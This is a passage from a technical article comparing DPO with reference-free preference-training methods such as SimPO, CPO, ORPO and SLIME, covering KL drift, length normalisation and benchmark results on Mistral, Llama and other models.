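Limits on each round also do little to limit the total change. Suppose a model behaves badly one time in a thousand, and each round doubles the odds of that behaviour. The KL divergence from the latest reference is only 0.0004 nats in the first round and never exceeds 0.06 nats, so a developer who checked only that distance could approve every round. After ten rounds, the model behaves badly about half the time. The ten divergences add up to less than 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 2.8 nats from the original model.

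The available measurements confirm that policies move further from the SFT model when the reference is updated. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that their methods with reference updates produced better answers at higher divergences from that model. General abilities barely changed. On MixEval, a broad set of knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama 3 Base averaged 71.2 after ordinary DPO and 71.1 or 71.3 with updates. The safety results are less informative because attempts to elicit forbidden answers succeeded at least 94% of the time with or without updates, which left little room to detect further deterioration.

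These measurements don't cover the kinds of drift that a reward is most likely to miss, such as changes in opinions or in needless refusals. A developer could test for these with fairly little work by keeping the original model and comparing each new reference with it on a fixed set of prompts before adopting the new reference.

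## Can preference training do without a reference model?

Several methods introduced in 2024 drop the reference model from the loss, partly to save time and memory. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that their method ran about 20% faster than a standard version of DPO and used about 10% less peak memory. DPO can also save memory by storing the reference probabilities in advance, so the case for these methods depends mainly on how good the resulting models are.

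### No reference means a uniform reference

Deleting the reference model from the log-ratio reward leaves β log π(y|x), and the DPO loss for a pair becomes

loss = −log σ( β log π(c|x) − β log π(r|x) )

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with stronger reference models appeared earlier, also studied this loss. They prove that it follows from a different objective, by the same steps that lead from the standard objective to DPO:

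maximise: expected reward + β × H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers. To see how this relates to the usual penalty, suppose a prompt has N possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ ref) = log N − H(π)

Since log N is a constant, penalising divergence from this uniform model is the same as rewarding entropy. Deleting the reference from DPO therefore replaces it with a baseline that assigns every possible string the same probability.

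With β at 1, a uniform reference gives the preference matching that Xiao and colleagues wanted, regardless of the starting model. It also has the same drawback, because a uniform model doesn't favour English over gibberish. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 strings of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 32,000, so nearly all of a uniform model's probability goes to nonsense close to the maximum length.

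Removing the reference model also makes the pairs that the initial model ranks wrongly count for more at the start of training than those it ranks correctly, as in Chen and colleagues' runs with γ at 0. The loss now measures whether the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one, rather than how far it has advanced since training began.

### A direct test on Mistral 7B

Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral 7B SFT model with this loss and compared it with ordinary DPO. They also tried a third version, whose reference is the probability the SFT model assigns to the answer when the prompt is left out. The table gives each version's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score at its best β.

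| Reference in the loss | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length in tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 | – |
| SFT model with the prompt (DPO) | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| None | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 | 100 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 | 0.01 |

Training without a reference model still improved the model a good deal. It ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were twice as long as DPO's and scored lower. The version that left the prompt out of the reference model's input produced answers almost as short as DPO's, so at least in this experiment, the reference model didn't need the prompt to keep length under control. The scores of the last two versions differ by only about six questions out of 804, which could easily be chance.

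The best β without a reference was 100, ten thousand times the best value for DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy helps keep the output from degenerating. A large β may also help because it makes training stop early on each pair. At β = 100, a pair's weight falls to 0.7% of its maximum once the chosen answer is 0.05 nats ahead, so training has little further effect on a pair after correcting its ranking.

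### What CPO, ORPO and SimPO use instead

The best-known reference-free methods each add something to this bare loss. CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which its developers first used for machine translation, adds a likelihood term:

loss = −log σ( β log π(c|x) − β log π(r|x) ) − λ log π(c|x)

The last term is ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer, with weight λ. It opposes likelihood displacement because it raises the loss when the chosen answer becomes less likely. It anchors the model to the text of the chosen answers instead of to another model's probabilities.

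Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. They had found that training a small model on chosen answers alone made the rejected answers more likely too, so they added a mild penalty for the rejected ones. Let P(y) be the exponential of an answer's average log probability per token, and let odds(y) be P(y) / (1 − P(y)). The loss is

loss = −log P(c) − λ log σ( log( odds(c) / odds(r) ) )

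If the model assigns a probability P of 0.6 to the chosen answer and 0.4 to the rejected one, the log of the odds ratio is 0.81, while the log of the probability ratio is 0.41. A loss based on the odds ratio therefore reaches the same value with less separation between the answers. Hong and colleagues argue that this avoids suppressing the rejected answer too strongly in a model that hasn't been through SFT. The advantage disappears when both values of P are small, because the two ratios are then nearly equal. For Mistral, the weight on the odds-ratio term, λ, was only 0.1, so most of the training was imitation of the chosen answers.

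The ORPO paper's comparisons with DPO are hard to interpret. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 70.9% of the time when the trained model had 1.3 billion parameters, but only 41.7% of the time when it had 125 million. The paper's DPO run on Llama 2 7B produced output that couldn't be evaluated, which suggests that the settings for DPO were poor.

Better settings for DPO can reverse its ranking against ORPO. ORPO's Mistral model has a length-controlled score of 14.7 on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, above Zephyr, which used DPO with β at 0.1. Liu and colleagues' DPO model, with β at 0.01, scored 16.25. That model and ORPO's went through different training stages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model, but the result does undermine the claim that ORPO had beaten DPO.

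SimPO uses the average log probability per token and a fixed target margin m (which the paper calls γ). With |y| as the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|c|) log π(c|x) − (β/|r|) log π(r|x) − m )

SimPO's two changes replace two things that the reference model does in DPO. The first is correcting for length. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and the policy gives both an average log probability of −1 nat per token. Their totals are −200 and −100, so without a correction the loss treats the preferred answer as much less likely than the rejected one, and training inflates the probability of long text. In DPO, the reference model's totals are also lower for long answers, so subtracting them removes much of the difference. SimPO instead divides each answer's total log probability by its length.

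The second is to set a margin. In DPO, the policy's log-probability gap between the two answers must exceed the reference model's gap, which varies from pair to pair. SimPO uses the same margin, m, for every pair. With the settings for one Mistral model, β = 2 and m = 1.6, the chosen answer's log-probability must be 0.8 nats per token higher than the rejected answer's before the predicted chance of choosing it passes 50%.

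### How SimPO compared with DPO

Meng and colleagues tested these methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. As in Pan, Shen and colleagues' experiments, only the "Instruct" models trained on pairs of their own answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
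| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 or 12.3 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but CPO and ORPO, which also do without a reference model, scored below DPO in every column, so removing the reference model was not enough to produce SimPO's gain. The paper prints two different figures for CPO on Llama 3 Base.

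The comparison was reasonably fair to DPO, though Meng and colleagues searched more settings for SimPO. They tried four learning rates for every method. DPO also had three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), making 12 combinations, while SimPO had two values of β and six margins, making 48. The wider search gave SimPO more chances of a lucky result, but that probably doesn't explain a consistent lead of this size.

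Length normalisation accounted for much of SimPO's performance. Without it, SimPO's scores on the two Mistral models fell to 11.9 and 19.1, both below DPO's, and the output contained long, repetitive passages. Setting the margin to zero lowered the scores less, to 16.8 and 30.9.

Adding length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model raised its score on Mistral Base from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO's 21.5, but lowered its score on Mistral Instruct from 26.8 to 21.7. Meng and colleagues point out that preferred answers tended to be longer in the dataset used for Mistral Base, but not in the one used for Mistral Instruct. SimPO's advantage over DPO on Mistral Base therefore seems to come mostly from its treatment of length, but its advantage on Mistral Instruct needs another explanation. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 later combined length normalisation with a reference model.

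Better labels narrowed the difference between the methods. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the preferred answers for Llama 3 Instruct, the length-corrected win rate rose to 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. Both had an uncorrected win rate of 47.5%.

### A controlled comparison of eight methods

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave each method the same SFT stage and preference pairs, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO normally has no β inside its preference term and no separate SFT stage, so they added both and removed its likelihood term. They made the same changes to ASFT, a related method.

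In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a separate SFT stage and removing the likelihood term from ORPO's loss raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8, for the original one-stage version, to 24.1. DPO scored 23.4. ORPO scored only 13.4 when it had the separate SFT stage but kept the likelihood term.

The losses in the main comparison are either pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

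| Method | Type of loss | Reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the same was true for Mistral 7B. Using a reference model made no consistent difference. Pairwise methods without one did slightly better than those with one, but the only pointwise method without one came last. APO-Zero, one of the lower-ranked methods, is the anchored loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had found useful for data better than the model's own answers.

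Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste the model's capacity by continuing to adjust it on pairs it already ranks correctly. Pairwise losses had no clear advantage for a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data, and no advantage on the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, where seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

One result favoured keeping the reference model. When the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of the usual data, DPO and IPO outperformed the other methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't explain why. A poorly prepared model may be easier to damage, but the reference model in those runs was equally poorly prepared.

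### Where reference-free training breaks down

Reference-free methods seem to need more careful tuning. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) used SimPO to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin they tried, and the probabilities of the answers fell extremely low. SimPO worked well at one-fifth of that rate.

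Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, also saw SimPO fail. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and SimPO reduced Gemma 3 4B's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 after SFT to 0.7. Their own reference-free loss has three parts:

- a likelihood term for the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.1
- a penalty that grows when a token in the rejected answer becomes very unlikely
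- a margin term that stops pushing the answers apart once the gap between them is wide enough

The second part resembles the floor that Pal and colleagues added to DPO, but their floor protected the chosen answer and depended on the reference model's probabilities. SLIME's threshold is the same for every token, regardless of the probability the initial model assigned to it.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
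|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.5 | 32.1 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 11.1 | 39.0 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 7.6 | 25.8 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 9.7 | 39.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME and DPO are close on these Arena-Hard scores. SLIME led more clearly on MT-Bench, but Meng and colleagues found that benchmark poor at separating methods. Afanasyev and Iov also used the same learning rate for every method and set DPO's β to 0.1, without tuning either value to the method. Their results show that SimPO can fail badly with unsuitable settings, but not that SLIME is better than a well-tuned alternative.

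Removing the likelihood term lowered SLIME's Arena-Hard score on Gemma from 13.1 to 11.1. This seems to conflict with the ORPO result above, and with Meng and colleagues' finding that adding such a term to SimPO cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. SLIME's small weight on the term may explain some of the difference. The term also protects some abilities that chat benchmarks don't measure. In Meng and colleagues' test, it raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1.

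### Why the offline method can fail online

All of these methods work offline, on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether the objective behind them, reward plus entropy, would also work online. In online training, the policy generates new answers as it trains and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others used an entropy bonus divided by answer length.

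With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, all three model sizes over-optimised at that rate. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion models trained stably at a tenth of the rate, but the 1-billion model did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion model was no better than its SFT version at any of the six bonus sizes, even at a twentieth of the rate. Each setting had only one run, so the 2.8-billion model's odd result may be partly chance.

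The KL penalty grows as the policy moves towards text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so it can't pull the policy back. Suppose the policy has drifted and generates a garbled 50-token summary. The policy assigns it a log probability of −100 nats, and the SFT model, which is the reference, assigns it −250. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 from the reward, while the entropy bonus adds 0.05 × 100/50 = 0.1.

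Neither tighter limits on each update nor reversing the sign of the entropy term prevented over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, although reversing the sign did prevent it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Offline training avoids part of this problem because other models, or an earlier version of the same one, have already written the answers, so the policy can't generate a garbled summary that the reward model overrates and then train on it. Training can still move probability to text outside the dataset, as the experiments on likelihood displacement showed, but the loss never rewards that text directly.

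### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answer

Online training without a reference model is nevertheless common for mathematics and programming. DAPO, ByteDance's 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, has no KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Olmo 3 and GLM-4.5 also have no KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model finds a correct solution to a problem once in a million attempts, and a correct answer has a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy solves the problem only about 2% of the time. With no penalty, it solves the problem every time, so if the program's check is reliable, the penalty only makes correct solutions less frequent. In practice, training also has to find such a rare solution before it can reinforce it.

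Suppose instead that the one-in-a-million answer is nonsense that a reward model overrates by 1. The calculation is the same, but the penalty is now useful because it keeps the nonsense down to 2%. A weaker penalty makes it easier for a model to find rare correct solutions, but also rare errors in a learned reward. Fu and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards fit this, as a stronger KL penalty improved the win rate.

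Training on learned preferences without a penalty for moving away from the reference model requires some other protection, such as early stopping, a bounded reward or fresh human comparisons. Olmo 3 drops the reference model in reinforcement learning but keeps it in the DPO stage, which trains on preference pairs.

Even reliable checks cover only part of a model's behaviour. A program that confirms a numerical answer cannot detect whether the model has become ruder or more willing to help with something dangerous.

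### What still anchors a reference-free model

Training with a reference-free loss takes a limited number of small steps from the initial weights, so the result remains close to the initial model in many ways. The initial model would have no influence if training reached the exact optimum of the loss, but real training stops short of it. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's divergence from the SFT model stayed fairly small, although nothing in the loss limits that divergence. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to retain what they know.

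Their experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct show how much the learning rate matters. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| SimPO's learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the chat score by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. A developer looking only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the most damaging setting. The learning rate made little difference to Gemma 2 9B, so a rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

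The choice of when to stop training has a similar effect. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's loss and the bare reference-free loss have no minimum when each pair has one label. Meng and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, which suggests that the two can sometimes substitute for each other.

The training data also help keep the model close to its starting point. When both answers in a pair come from the initial model, as in Meng and colleagues' Instruct experiments, training mostly chooses among things the model already does. Pairs written by other models do less to keep it close.

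These anchors are harder to control than a reference model. A low learning rate slows useful and harmful changes alike, and a developer can't use it to keep the model close to a particular set of behaviours. A low learning rate also ties the baseline to the starting weights. Liu and colleagues improved one Mistral model by using a better one as the reference, but a reference-free loss doesn't include a second model.
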